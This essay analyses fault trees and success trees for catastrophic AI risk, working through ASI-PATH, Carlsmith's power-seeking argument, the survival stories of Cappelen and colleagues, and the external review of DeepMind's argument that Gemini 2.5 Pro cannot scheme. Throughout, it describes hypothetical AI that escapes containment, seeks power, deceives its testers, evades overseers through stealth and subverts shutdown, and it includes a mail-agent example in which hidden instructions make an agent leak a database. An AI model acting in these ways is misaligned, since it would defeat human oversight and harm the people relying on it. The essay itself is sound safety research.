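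The paper is inconsistent about how these two groups combine. It first says that containment fails if takeoff limits *or* superintelligence containment fails, but then restates this as the AI taking off *and* the resulting superintelligence not being contained. AND fits the paper's definition better, because containment means any measure that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage, and a superintelligence in a secure container has no such advantage. An AND gate gives C 6 × 2 = 12 minimal cut sets, and an OR gate gives 6 + 2 = 8.

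The choice of gate also affects which findings are decisive. Suppose engineers could guarantee that every superintelligence would be in a container it could not escape. That would rule out T with the AND gate but not with the OR gate, because a takeoff would still count as a failure of containment.

For H, the paper distinguishes three lines of work on making an AI's goals safe. Some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety before launch. Others want to steer the AI's goals during takeoff with reward and punishment, as parents do with a child. The third line covers every other approach. Each line can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes ten basic events per line and thirty in all. If success in any one line is enough to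 make the goals safe, they are unsafe only when all three lines fail, which can happen in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways.

On these readings of the gates, the full tree has 7 × 12 × 1,000 = 84,000 minimal cut sets. (The count assumes that the basic events can vary freely, which isn't quite true. Steering an AI's goals during takeoff takes time, so a fast takeoff guarantees that this line of work fails.)

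P, N and D are the only basic events that appear in all 84,000 cut sets. They are also among the hardest to investigate. P depends on what physics and human ingenuity allow. N and D concern the behaviour of a superintelligence, and there is none to test. The paper can only report disagreement about N. Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative, while others argue that almost any simple goal would be dangerous in a powerful enough AI. On D, the paper cites Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage could not be deterred.

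Laboratories can more easily test whether a particular system is a specialist in AI research. But showing that no such specialist will exist removes only 12,000 of the 84,000 cut sets. How much this lowers the risk depends on the probabilities of the remaining cut sets, which can't be inferred from their number.

### Undecided gates

Barrett and Baum also drew H in a second way, organized by safety measures. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and anything else that might help. They could also take measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one successful measure would be enough or all would have to work, so they labelled both gates in this drawing "AND/OR?".

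F1 to F4 stand for the failures of the four built-in measures, in the order just given, and K stands for the failure of measures during takeoff. There are four possible trees. The last column of the table gives the probability of H if the failures are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Gate joining K to the built-in measures | Gate joining F1 to F4 | Minimal cut sets of H | Probability of H |
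|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | {F1, F2, F3, F4, K} | 0.03 |
| AND | OR | {F1, K}, {F2, K}, {F3, K}, {F4, K} | 0.47 |
| OR | AND | {F1, F2, F3, F4}, {K} | 0.53 |
| OR | OR | {F1}, {F2}, {F3}, {F4}, {K} | 0.97 |

Depending on the gates, the same five basic events with the same probabilities can give H a probability anywhere from 3% to 97%. Suppose researchers prove that an AI's goals will stay stable, so F2 is absent. The proof rules out H, and therefore T, if both gates are ANDs, but it only lowers the probability of H from 97% to 94% if both are ORs.

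Barrett and Baum suggest handling this by assigning a probability to each combination of gates. Equal weights give an average of 0.5 for H, but that average wouldn't show whether the stability proof had been decisive or had made little difference. Barrett and Baum name the combination of measures needed for safe goals as a key uncertainty, which testing basic events can't resolve because it concerns the gates.

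### What the authors claimed

ASI-PATH also uses influence diagrams, which show how some variables affect others and include decisions as well as chance events. The paper attaches five possible interventions to the tree. Review boards could stop risky projects or insist on containment. Funding and encouragement could increase research on safe goals. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff. Confining an AI and having other AIs police it both make escape less likely.

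None of the arrows for these interventions leads to P, N or D, the three basic events in every cut set. The paper says its selection of arrows is illustrative, so this may be an accident, but it is hard to think of an intervention that would change whether takeoff is possible.

The paper makes modest claims for its model. It calls the model "ASI-PATH 1.0", says it is expected to change, and offers it as a communication tool, a guide to reducing risk and a foundation for later quantitative work. Its claims about the method are more confident. It concedes that losing control to a machine is a new kind of risk, but says the analysis is "not fundamentally different" from that of other technological catastrophes, since it still involves pathways, events and conditions.

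They assigned no probabilities, leaving that to future work. They treated every event as simply true or false because they judged many of the parameters highly uncertain and thought that estimating them properly would require much more research. The paper therefore doesn't estimate how likely the catastrophe is or how much any of the five interventions would help.

### Adding a branch

A list of cut sets covers only the pathways included in the fault tree. ASI-PATH deliberately leaves out AI catastrophes that don't involve recursive self-improvement, while acknowledging that other scenarios may also do great harm. A negative finding therefore doesn't rule out those other scenarios.

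Suppose developers could reach superintelligence through their own research, without a self-improving seed AI. Call this Q. It is an alternative to P and S together, so it goes under an OR gate beside them:

T′ = (P · S + Q) · C · H · N · D.

The tree now has two minimal cut sets, {P, S, C, H, N, D} and {Q, C, H, N, D}, so P and S are no longer necessary for the top event. A proof that recursive self-improvement can't work would rule out T but not T′. C, H, N and D are still in both cut sets, so showing that any one of them is absent would rule out both T and T′.

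A branch at the very top has a larger effect. Let U be the event that AI leads to a major global catastrophe of any kind, and suppose that there is just one other way for this to happen. An AI system enables a hostile group to make a pandemic pathogen (E), the group releases it (F), and public health measures fail to stop it (W). Then

U = P · S · C · H · N · D + E · F · W.

The two cut sets share no events, so no single event is necessary any more. T had six minimal path sets of one event each. U has eighteen, each pairing one of the original six events with one of the three new ones.

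If each of the original six events has a probability of 0.5 given those before it in the formula, T has a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016. If the new branch has a probability of 0.01 and is independent of the original one, U has a probability of about 0.025. A proof that takeoff is impossible would still reduce the probability of T to zero, but it would reduce that of U only to 0.01, because T is only one of the two ways U can occur.

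The definition of the top event can also hide a branch. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over humanity is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that losing control is already catastrophic needs only the tree for L (P · S · C). A proof that superintelligences become benevolent would rule out T without affecting this person's top event.

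Analysts often add a branch labelled "other" to make a tree formally complete, and ASI-PATH has several in its lower layers. However, no one can test for "other". To show that S is absent, an analyst would have to rule out four named routes to a seed AI, as well as "other AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "other novel design" and "other seed AI". One of these might have been negligible in 2017 and important a few years later. An analyst can still use these branches to assign a probability to whatever the named ones miss.

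### Looking for what is missing

Later researchers have proposed more systematic ways to find missing branches. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the broader practice that includes fault trees and that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents. They think fault trees can be insufficient for AI for two reasons. Engineers can't yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. An AI system can also find failure paths that nobody included in the diagram, a bit like a control system that rewrites its own logic while running.

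They instead index hazards by four aspects of the AI system and its surroundings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, the tools and access that let it act, and the parts of the world where harm could occur. Each aspect divides into more specific levels, ending in individual hazards. For example, an assessor might take phishing from an existing catalogue of cyberattacks and add an AI version of it under knowledge of psychology.

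The assessor takes each aspect in turn, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system while the others stay fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. In fault-tree terms, the assessor is searching for cut sets that are missing only one event. This search could well lead to the pathogen branch, starting either from knowledge of biology or from harms to public health.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that no one can list every way AI could cause harm. They aim for full coverage only at the upper levels of their index, and offer the individual hazards as examples for assessors to supplement. They choose breadth over depth, arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems sensible for finding branches, but an assessor can look under every heading in the index and still miss something. The categories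 overlap by design, which makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but an analyst who turned the list into a fault tree would need to check that they had not entered the same event twice.

Touzet and colleagues keep the classical methods and recommend using several together. Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forwards from something that has happened, so it can lead to harms that nobody had chosen as a top event. In one of their examples, a developer releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether it reaches critical infrastructure. They also discuss System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between a system and its controllers, including ones in which no component has failed.

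They contrast this with the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to make the argument credible, not for every way the system could do harm. Citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they warn that a compelling argument can hide plausible failures that nobody has examined. A proof that one of the six conditions in ASI-PATH is absent could also hide such failures if readers took it to rule out every AI catastrophe.

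Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, are more doubtful that anyone can complete the tree. Besides objecting that classical risk assessment presumes analysts can specify failure modes in advance, they point out that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogues of attacks. Loss of control is even harder to cover because it has no historical cases to learn from. No field has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

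The workshop concluded that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such a model can still help to compare interventions or find the dominant pathways, but it is less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. However, an estimate that omits some branches could still be too high if the analyst has overestimated the branches in the tree.

### One chance in eight

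A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been through peer review, supplies the numbers that ASI-PATH left out, though for a different tree. Its top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Six threats can lead there, and each has to get past two or three barriers, such as sandboxing, monitoring or international rules. The tree is therefore an OR gate over six AND gates, with six minimal cut sets. These are the preprint's central values, with the barriers for each threat multiplied together:

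| Threat | Probability of the threat | Probability that all its barriers fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.110 | 0.020 |
| Deception by a misaligned AI | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| Lock-in of values that no one can correct | 0.12 | 0.124 | 0.015 |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 0.14 | 0.156 | 0.022 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.248 | 0.025 |

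The products add up to 0.124, or 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, the preprint gives each input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the ranges and recalculates the total 1,000 times. The median is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The inputs come from existing books, papers, surveys and online discussions rather than a new survey of experts, and many of the numbers are loose inferences. The 18% for power-seeking, for instance, comes partly from a survey in which the median respondent put the risk of extinction at 5%. The 50% to 70% failure rate for sandboxing draws on accounts of role-playing games in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. According to the notes on many other entries, the number does not appear directly in the source.

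The preprint presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for its result. But one of those estimates is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's, of more than 10% by 2070, and his report is also one of the preprint's main sources of inputs, so some agreement is to be expected.

The narrow interval is misleading as well. The simulation draws every input separately, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. But if the experts behind the numbers are too optimistic about one barrier, they are probably too optimistic about others. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the top gives about 30%. Neither extreme is likely, but both use only the preprint's own figures.

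The simulation also includes only the six given threats, with no branch for "other", so its interval doesn't account for any threat the tree omits. A seventh threat of average size would add about two percentage points and raise the total to about 15%, above the top of the interval.

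## Carlsmith's six premises and the survival stories: what rules a scenario out

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), one of the preprint's main sources, makes a much more careful argument. Carlsmith breaks the worry that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070 into six premises and puts a probability on each, mainly so that readers can see exactly where they disagree with him.

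Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, fairly accurately, what the system would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith thinks a capable planner with a flawed objective would often have a reason to seek and keep power, because money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective. In this argument, a system is misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it would actually meet after deployment.

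| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far hold | Probability that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
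| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. When he tried low and high values for the original probabilities, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

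Carlsmith's estimates imply a two-thirds probability that the chain breaks at premise 1 or premise 3. On premise 3, a developer needs only a system that does not seek power in the situations it will meet, though Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power in any situation. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

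### One cut set, and some ways round it

As a fault tree, Carlsmith's argument has a single minimal cut set with six members, the same shape as the upper gates of ASI-PATH, so the failure of any one premise blocks the scenario. Multiplying the probabilities is exact even if the premises are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, classifies Carlsmith's argument as a conjunctive model, in which a disaster requires several conditions together. The disaster can therefore be no more probable than its least probable condition. Showing that premise 5 has at most a 1% chance of being true would cap the probability of the whole scenario at 1%, whatever the probabilities of the other five premises.

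The cap applies only to the scenario in which all six premises hold. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and gives three examples in which a premise fails. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives (premise 2). Someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, although it never looked attractive (premise 3). Or a system that doesn't qualify as APS might seek power anyway (premise 1). He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. An AI could also gain control quietly, through persuasion and powers that people handed to it, without causing the trillion dollars of damage that premise 4 requires.

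The premises that look easiest to refute are necessary only for a particular route to the top event. Premises 2 and 3 are reasons to expect dangerous systems to be deployed, but the danger could arise even if they were false. It is much harder to see how the top event could occur if premise 5 were false, but that premise comes close to restating the top event. Carlsmith still says that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false, which is reasonable if the other routes are as unlikely as he thinks.

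### Exchanging AND and OR

The success tree shows how the top event fails to occur. It is the fault tree with every event negated and the AND and OR gates swapped. The swap works because "A and B" is false when at least one is false, while "A or B" is false only when both are.

In the mail-agent example, the agent leaks the database if it obeys hidden instructions (A) and either holds a password (B) or is able to break in (C). Negating the formula T = A · (B + C) gives

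not-T = not-A + (not-B · not-C).

The two terms on the right correspond to the minimal path sets given earlier, {A} and {B, C}. Nicoletti and colleagues define path sets as the cut sets of the negated formula, so any program that finds cut sets can also find path sets.

The success tree for Carlsmith's argument joins the denials of his six premises with an OR gate. He writes out this version in an appendix to check whether optimistic wording changes his answer. He gives the denials probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each on the assumption that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. Together they give about a 95% chance of avoiding the scenario, which matches his original estimate of about a 5% chance that it happens.

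### The rule for ruling out

Most trees have several cut sets, so one negative finding is seldom enough to rule out the top event. Negative findings rule it out exactly when they cover at least one event in every minimal cut set.

If the findings rule out at least one event in every minimal cut set, the top event does not occur, because every combination sufficient for it is missing an event. If they rule out none of the events in some minimal cut set, all of those events may still occur, and if they do, the top event occurs too.

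A set of events that includes at least one member of every minimal cut set is a path set, because the top event cannot occur if none of the events in the set occur. Equivalently, then, the findings rule out the top event exactly when the events they exclude contain a minimal path set. This rule assumes that the tree is complete and coherent and that its basic events can occur in any combination.

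To see the rule at work, widen the mail-agent threat to cover any theft of the database by an outsider:

```
T   The customer database reaches an outsider
    OR
    ├── The agent sends it
    │       AND
    │       ├── A   The agent obeys instructions hidden in its mail
    │       └── The agent can read the database
    │               OR
    │               ├── B   The agent holds a password
    │               └── C   The agent is able to break in without one
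    └── The outsider logs in and copies it
            AND
            ├── D   The database accepts logins from outside the office
            └── E   The outsider has an employee's password
```

The minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {D, E}. The success tree gives

not-T = (not-A + not-B · not-C) · (not-D + not-E),

which multiplies out to four minimal path sets: {A, D}, {A, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}. The table shows what different findings achieve. For illustration, each basic event has a probability of 0.5, independently of the rest.

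| Shown to be absent | Cut sets that remain | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {A, B}, {A, C}, {D, E} | 0.53 |
| A | {D, E} | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | {D, E} | 0.25 |
| B and D | {A, C} | 0.25 |
| A and D | None | 0 |

A company that proves its agent immune to hidden instructions has closed two of the three routes, but the outsider can still log in until the company turns off outside logins. Also showing that the agent has no password and can't break in adds nothing, because those findings concern the routes already closed.

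Real tests rarely establish absence with certainty, but the rule can still limit how probable T is. Suppose the company's tests leave a 3% chance that A is present and a 2% chance that D is. T can't occur unless at least one of them is present, so its probability is at most 5%, however the events are correlated. In general, the probability of the top event is at most the sum of the probabilities, after testing, of the members of any path set.

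### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in effect build a success tree. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way for one of these premises to be false. By "destroy" they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they look a few thousand years ahead.

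They find four main stories, and describe them as layers of protection of which only one has to work. Their account of what a ban and effective oversight would require supplies the two AND gates:

```
S   Humanity survives the threat from AI
    OR
    ├── Technical plateau: the science is too hard for anyone
    │   to build extremely powerful AI
    ├── Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research
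    │       AND
    │       ├── Decision-makers believe AI is extremely dangerous
    │       ├── They judge that the risks outweigh the benefits
    │       └── They manage to act together
    ├── Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep
    │   them from destroying humanity
    └── Oversight: people stop the systems that would do so
            AND
            ├── People reliably detect them
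            └── People reliably disable them
```

Swapping the AND and OR gates gives a fault tree with 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 minimal cut sets, each containing one failure from each story. Someone defending one story has to establish every condition listed under it but can ignore the other three stories.

The technical plateau story requires more than superintelligence being impossible. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities might be dangerous enough to destroy humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. AI must also stay too weak to enable a terrorist group to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge arguments that progress will stall, for instance because developers run out of human-written text to train on, but think these arguments apply more to the coming decades than to the coming millennia.

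A ban also has to last for thousands of years, although every developer would profit from breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a ban, but the small accidents that are likely to happen are unlikely to persuade anyone, and an accident huge enough to be persuasive is less likely. In their thought experiment, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

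If such cases are realistic, the fault tree is not coherent, because the failure of a safety measure would make disaster more likely through the oversight branch and less likely through the cultural one. Evidence that the safety measure works would then no longer count only in favour of survival, so the rule for ruling out scenarios would need more care. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accidents that do happen as grounds for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

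The alignment story is less demanding than it sounds, because the AIs would only have to be indifferent to humanity. They might, for example, spend their time on obscure mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues still expect conflict, because companies will want AI workers that pursue their employer's interests against other people's, and because almost any goal requires scarce resources. If an indifferent AI left Earth, the laboratories would build another one that they could exploit.

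The main problem for oversight is that human supervisors, shutdown switches and lie detectors for AI can all fail, and small risks add up over thousands of years. Keeping the total risk below 10% for 1,000 years would require a yearly risk below about one in 10,000, if the years are independent. Better AI could improve the safety tools, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which a new capability gets ahead of the tools.

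To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. They do this for several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
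| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, where the optimist's chance is only about three times the pessimist's. Another forecaster gives each survival story a probability between 5% and 25%. The paper puts the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, because that is the probability of all four stories failing at 75% each.

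Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the risk to 5% or less. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% rests on their judgement that more confidence in the stories would be unreasonable. They present no data for estimating any layer's reliability.

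They hope that starting with survival will shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity survives instead of only finding flaws in stories of destruction. But the logic is the same as Carlsmith's, because in both models destruction requires several things together and one success prevents it. They note that negating any premise of a similar argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung yields a survival story. However, leaving a survival story out of a success tree makes the risk look too high, whereas leaving a route out of a fault tree makes it look too low.

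### Conjunctive or disjunctive?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks this structure is wrong. He holds that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures would be enough for things to go badly, so survival requires many things to go right. For example, someone would have to build an aligned system and then use it quickly enough to end the danger from everyone else's systems.

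Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what survival requires, and rewording their models won't settle that. Describing Carlsmith's model in terms of survival turns its AND gate into an OR gate but leaves the probability unchanged. Soares's model has an AND gate on the survival side. Suppose six safeguards each work with probability 0.8, independently. Humanity survives with probability 0.9999 if any one of them is enough, as in Carlsmith's model, but with probability 0.26 if all six have to work, as in Soares's.

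Part of the disagreement arises because some basic events are themselves compound. Carlsmith's premise 4 is that *some* deployed systems seek power on a large scale, so it is already an OR over every deployed system. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of such a failure, the probability that at least one fails is 0.64. Likewise, the alignment story, though it looks like a single condition, requires every extremely powerful system to have tolerable goals. The EA Forum entry calls purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models simplifications, since a real disaster could need two conditions together or a third one alone.

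A more important disagreement is over how much follows from one failure. Soares expects alignment to be extremely difficult and doubts that countermeasures will work, so a single failure anywhere could be fatal. Carlsmith expects warning signs first, at least if capabilities improve gradually. Companies might then recall products, governments might pass laws or ban some systems, and other AIs could help with defence, so a failure would have to get past all of these. He also thinks this correction could break down, especially if AI speeds up AI development. Someone who is unsure how fast AI will progress should probably also be unsure about the structure of the fault tree.

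Disjunctive models can also mislead. A list of everything that has to go right may leave out ways people cope without a plan, as they have with many earlier dangers, and each omission makes survival look less likely than it is.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute, called a related worry about arguments like Carlsmith's the "multiple-stage fallacy." Breaking a claim into many stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to make the claim look less likely than it is. Carlsmith distinguishes three reasons for this.

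When people estimate the probability of a premise, they may not fully take into account that the earlier premises are assumed true. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each independently have a probability of 0.9, and if it is easy, each has 0.1. A forecaster should at first give each premise 0.5. But if premise 3 is true, alignment is probably hard, so the forecaster should raise premise 4 to 0.82 and, if premise 4 is also true, premise 5 to 0.89. The probability that all three hold is 0.365. A forecaster who forgets to update gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

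The number of premises may also affect the final probability. A forecaster who never assigns any premise more than 80% can give a three-premise argument at most about 51%, a six-premise argument about 26%, and a twelve-premise argument about 7%. The number is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list of claims, which includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment.

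Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, as in the examples of curiosity and accidental deployment. Carlsmith accepts this, which is why he calls his estimate a lower bound.

On the other two, his main defence is that his probabilities are conditional. He seems to have taken the conditions into account when choosing the numbers, since he writes that premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 2 and 3 hold, and that by the time premise 5 is in question, "things are looking dire". But he may still not have updated far enough. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak support, as he admits, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

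He also replies, more generally, that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that condensing an argument into one or two premises can hide this. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, since someone who simply names a probability of catastrophe may be biased in ways that are harder to see.

A small survey gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. This version took the invention of artificial general intelligence as given and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control. Bates also asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gives 18.7%. Among the 14 people who described themselves as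 at least marginally expert, the direct average was 39.1% and the product was 29.6%.

The products are lower than the direct answers, as Yudkowsky would predict, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. Even that gap may not reflect bias, because it could appear even if every respondent were perfectly consistent. If worried people give high answers at every step, the average of the individual products is higher than the product of the average answers.

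### Distributions in place of single numbers

To see how uncertainty about each step affects the overall risk estimate, Bates replaces the single number for each step with a distribution based on the spread of the survey answers. The headline estimate falls to 1.6%, and Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Suppose a scenario has two premises. The chance of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, we think both values equally likely, and they are independent. The product is then 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, with equal probability. It is below 0.1 in three cases out of four, because one low factor is enough to make the product low. So we probably live in a low-risk world, in Bates's sense. But the scenario's overall probability is still the average of the four products, 0.25, which is the same as 0.5 times 0.5.

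An interactive version of Carlsmith's model, built in the modelling software Analytica, shows the same thing with six premises. It includes estimates from researchers who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, and can give each premise a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. Widening the distributions around Carlsmith's own figures lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly moves the mean. The model assumes the uncertainties are not positively correlated. If they were, the mean would rise.

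Bates borrowed the method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. The spread of the distributions matters there because the answer is the probability that the number of civilizations is below one, and wider distributions make very low numbers more likely. For AI risk, however, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, which depends on both the low-risk and the high-risk worlds.

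Bates acknowledges that the fall in the median also depends on the shape of the tree. If survival instead requires two safeguards, each of which works with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, the median chance of survival is 0.09 and the mean is 0.25, so the median risk is 0.91 and the mean risk is 0.75. Uncertainty therefore puts the median risk above the mean in Soares's form, the reverse of its effect in Carlsmith's.

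Bates's practical advice still holds despite these objections. The essay recommends more research into which kind of world we live in, and suggests that the best place to start is whether alignment will turn out to be easy. In the two-premise example, learning that the chance of one premise is 0.1 would cut the risk from 0.25 to 0.05, and learning that it is 0.9 would raise the risk to 0.45. Even the lower figure would not rule the scenario out, because the premise could still be true.

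## DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, and its external review

A developer making an inability argument tries to show that a system cannot cause a harm because it lacks a capability the harm requires. The developer doesn't need to know the system's goals. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe the aim as showing that an AI could not cause severe harm even if it was trying to. They thought such arguments were appropriate for the models of April 2025, but warned that they "may stop applying soon".

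A month later Mary Phuong and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published an inability argument for the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat was scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, by a model that the company uses internally. In April 2026 a group outside the company published a detailed critique: Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. (This is not the Barrett of ASI-PATH.) As the reviewers report it, the argument makes two claims:

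- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts to get things done, and seeking out new information about one's own situation.

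### One cut set with two members

```
T   The model causes severe harm by scheming
    AND
    ├── S   It has top human-level stealth
    └── A   It has at least basic situational awareness
```

Since T = S · A, the only minimal cut set is {S, A}, and the minimal path sets are {S} and {A}. The absence of either S or A is therefore enough to rule out T.

The tree overstates the danger of a model that has both capabilities, because it treats them as sufficient, while DeepMind claimed only that they are necessary. The argument assumes a misaligned goal, which is therefore part of the causal field, but the model would also need an opportunity to do damage. Adding more members to the cut set wouldn't weaken the argument, since both capabilities would still be necessary.

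This structure gives some protection against bad tests, because the model can cause the harm only if the stealth tests and the awareness tests are both wrong.

The reviewers nevertheless object to it. The guidance they follow discourages arguments in which one of two claims is enough, and they recommend showing that the model lacks both capabilities. They doubt that harm needs the pair. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might cause harm if someone put the relevant facts in its prompt, and a model with no stealth might act openly among people who approve of what it is doing. If both objections are right, the AND gate becomes an OR gate. The table gives the possibilities:

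| What severe harm requires | Formula | Findings that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Both stealth and awareness | T = S · A | Either one absent |
| Awareness only | T = A | Awareness absent |
| Stealth only | T = S | Stealth absent |
| Either one | T = S + A | Both absent |
| Neither | T can occur without S or A | None |

Showing that both are absent rules out the harm in the first four rows but not the fifth, so the recommendation is sensible even for someone who believes DeepMind's premise.

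### How the review worked

The six reviewers each worked on the project about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. Its users state each claim, argument and piece of evidence separately, then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt one of them, until no credible doubt that could change the conclusion remains.

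The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid groupthink. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also modelled the deployed system, independently worked out how it could cause harm, assessed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the parts the argument most depends on.

To counter the developer's confirmation bias, the six reviewers followed Nancy Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. A reader can therefore expect a list of faults. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before.

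The reviewers also call the evaluations thoughtful and the argument clearly presented, and they commend DeepMind for publishing the tests. The argument avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's goals are aligned. They consider it more explicit about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. Their review of the argument's logic lists twenty defeaters, ten of which they label as already noted by DeepMind.

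It isn't clear that DeepMind meant the argument to support a deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later company document describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment, and they applied the standards for a case that supports such a decision, which a good research paper could easily fail to meet.

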